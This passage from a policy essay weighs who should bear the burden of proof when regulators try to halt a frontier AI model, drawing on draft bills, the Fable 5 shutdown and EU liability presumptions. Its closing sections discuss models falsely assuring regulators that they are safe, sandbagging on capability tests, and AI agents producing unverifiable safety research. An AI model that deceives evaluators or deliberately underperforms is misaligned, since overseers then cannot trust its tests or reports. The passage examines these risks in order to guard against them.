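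None of these accounts gives a standard of proof. If the bill doesn't set one, a court would probably start from a preponderance of the evidence, the usual civil standard that the Supreme Court confirmed in *E.M.D. Sales*. Commerce would then have to show that an imminent risk probably exists, not that a catastrophe will probably happen. Suppose strong evidence shows that a model has a 5% chance of causing mass deaths within weeks. The outcome would depend more on the definition of risk than on the standard of proof. Commerce could win if the judge accepts 5% as an imminent risk, but would lose if the judge takes "imminent" to mean likely.

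Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded to the complaint that the draft bill sets too high a burden of proof for Commerce. Mowshowitz reproduces his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Cimino wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace dangers, and to guard against abuse of a substantial power. He accepts that the burden should not be so high that the government cannot use the power when it needs to. Mowshowitz replies that workplace dangers are ordinary risks, while mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He would have the government halt the model first and let the developer challenge the order quickly in court.

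*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 20 October that the company would revise the draft. Cimino most firmly promised new wording for the provisions that override state laws, while he offered further discussion of the burden of proof. On 5 November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

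#### Halting a model without a public standard

One reason to make the government prove its case is that it might misuse its power. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives, partly because the draft gives the government less power to shut models down in an emergency. But he grants that someone who cares about safety might prefer to give the government less power if they did not trust the president to use it responsibly.

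The shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026 gives this worry some basis. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, and reportedly gave it as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed.

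Commerce relied on export-control law. As Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains, one of the provisions it cited covers an "unacceptable risk" that an item will be diverted to military intelligence in countries such as China or Russia. Commerce had never used these rules to control access to an AI model. It lifted the order on Fable 5 after nineteen days, under a privately negotiated agreement. Anthropic had the burden of proof throughout, but the government had published no criteria showing other developers what they would have to prove.

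#### Presumptions after harm has occurred

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) applies after someone is hurt. It covers software, including AI systems, and governs products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but Article 10 requires courts to presume some of these elements in certain cases.

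A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. It must presume the causal link if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof of a defect or causal link excessively difficult, the court must presume it once the injured person shows that it is likely. The directive's introductory text gives the example of a claim that would require explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

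This approach uses the developer's knowledge without requiring the developer to prove safety in advance. A chatbot company that withholds its test records may lose a lawsuit for that reason. But people can get compensation under the directive only after the damage, so it gives little protection against a catastrophe that kills the people who would sue or costs more than the company could pay.

### Who should have to prove safety

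Irreversible harm is a strong reason to put the burden on the developer, especially for short halts. Suppose leaving a dangerous model in use would do $1 billion of damage, and halting a safe one for three weeks would cost $50 million. Under Kaplan's rule, a court should halt the model if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 50 / (50 + 1,000), or about 5%. If the halt lasts a year and its cost grows in proportion, it would cost about $870 million and the threshold would rise to about 46%. This supports a low standard for an emergency order and a higher one for keeping it in place, which is roughly what Mowshowitz's proposal would allow.

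Halting a model can also do permanent harm, for example if the model would have helped researchers find a treatment sooner. Opponents of prior approval emphasize these lost benefits. Reason argues that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make companies spend time and money they could use to maintain America's lead in AI. Some safe products would never reach the public, just as the courts in Kaplow's analysis discourage some harmless conduct. Limiting the rule to a few companies reduces this loss. Baker Botts explains that the framework behind Anthropic's draft would cover a developer only if it builds very large models and either has more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

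A second reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they have most of the evidence. They hold the training data, the test results and the model itself, so they can usually produce proof more cheaply than a government can. The burden also affects their incentive to investigate, because a developer that may proceed when the evidence is inconclusive has little reason to pay for a test that might show that its system is unsafe. Under the AEGIS draft, Commerce would have to prove its case, but the developer would choose and pay the evaluators. Mowshowitz expects those evaluators to be the government's only observers inside the company.

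Stein's argument about the surgeon's records, however, implies that better access to evidence justifies only a burden of production. A legislature could therefore require full disclosure and leave the burden of persuasion on the government. To shift that burden as well, it needs the argument from irreversible harm.

Making the developer prove safety does not ensure that the proof is sound. A developer that writes its own safety case chooses the tests, much as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor designs his investigation so that its results just meet the judge's threshold. Outside evaluators help only if they have no reason to please the developer. The AEGIS draft would forbid payments that depend on an evaluation's result, but would not require evaluators to be licensed. Bullock expects evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".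 A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning the evaluators itself and requiring the developer to register its tests before running them.

The hardest objection to answer is that developers may be unable to meet the standard at all. Mowshowitz reports that eight American states are suing OpenAI to stop it from creating models that can improve themselves until it can ensure that they will be aligned with human values. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong alignment argument of the kind they sketch, so such an order could amount to a ban of unknown length. In *Addington*, the Supreme Court refused to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt partly because the state might never be able to provide it. Supporters of the states' request could answer that Addington's case involved an illness that needed treatment, whereas nobody has to build a self-improving model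 before knowing how to control it.

A developer can sometimes meet the burden of proof, without a lower standard, by making a narrower claim. A developer that can't prove a system would behave well everywhere might be able to prove that it could do little damage in twelve hours in an offline data centre. Buhl and colleagues design their sketch around such a setting, and say the sketch would not work where a few errors could be catastrophic. A regulator could approve the restricted use and require a new safety case before the developer gives the system more power.

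### What a model says about its own safety

A model's own assurances are very weak evidence for its developer's claim that the model is safe. Suppose 99% of safe models and 95% of dangerous ones say they are safe when asked. The likelihood ratio is 99/95, or about 1.04, so a regulator who was 50% confident that a model was safe would be only 51% confident after hearing its assurance. In Enoch, Spectre and Fisher's terms, the assurance is not sensitive to the truth, because a dangerous model would probably have given it too.

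A regulator can learn much more from a model's admission that it is dangerous. In the same example, 1% of safe models and 5% of dangerous ones make this admission, so it would raise the probability of danger from 50% to 83%. A developer could use the admission as a lead and look for other evidence. If the developer instead trained the model until the admissions stopped, that might remove the warning and leave the danger in place.

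Some evidence that looks independent also depends on the model's cooperation. A test of whether a model can write malicious code measures its ability only if the model tries. If the model deliberately does badly, its low score will support the developer's claim that it cannot do harm. Testers can reduce this risk by training the model on the task before they measure it, but they then need some assurance that it did not hold back during the training too.

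The same difficulty arises when AI systems do safety research. The agent in Buhl's sketch might write a paper showing that a new training method is safe, and the company might cite that paper in the safety case for its next system. The company is still the claimant, and the agent is more like an expert witness whose honesty is in dispute. A regulator would need the data and code behind the paper, and would need someone other than the agent to repeat the experiments.
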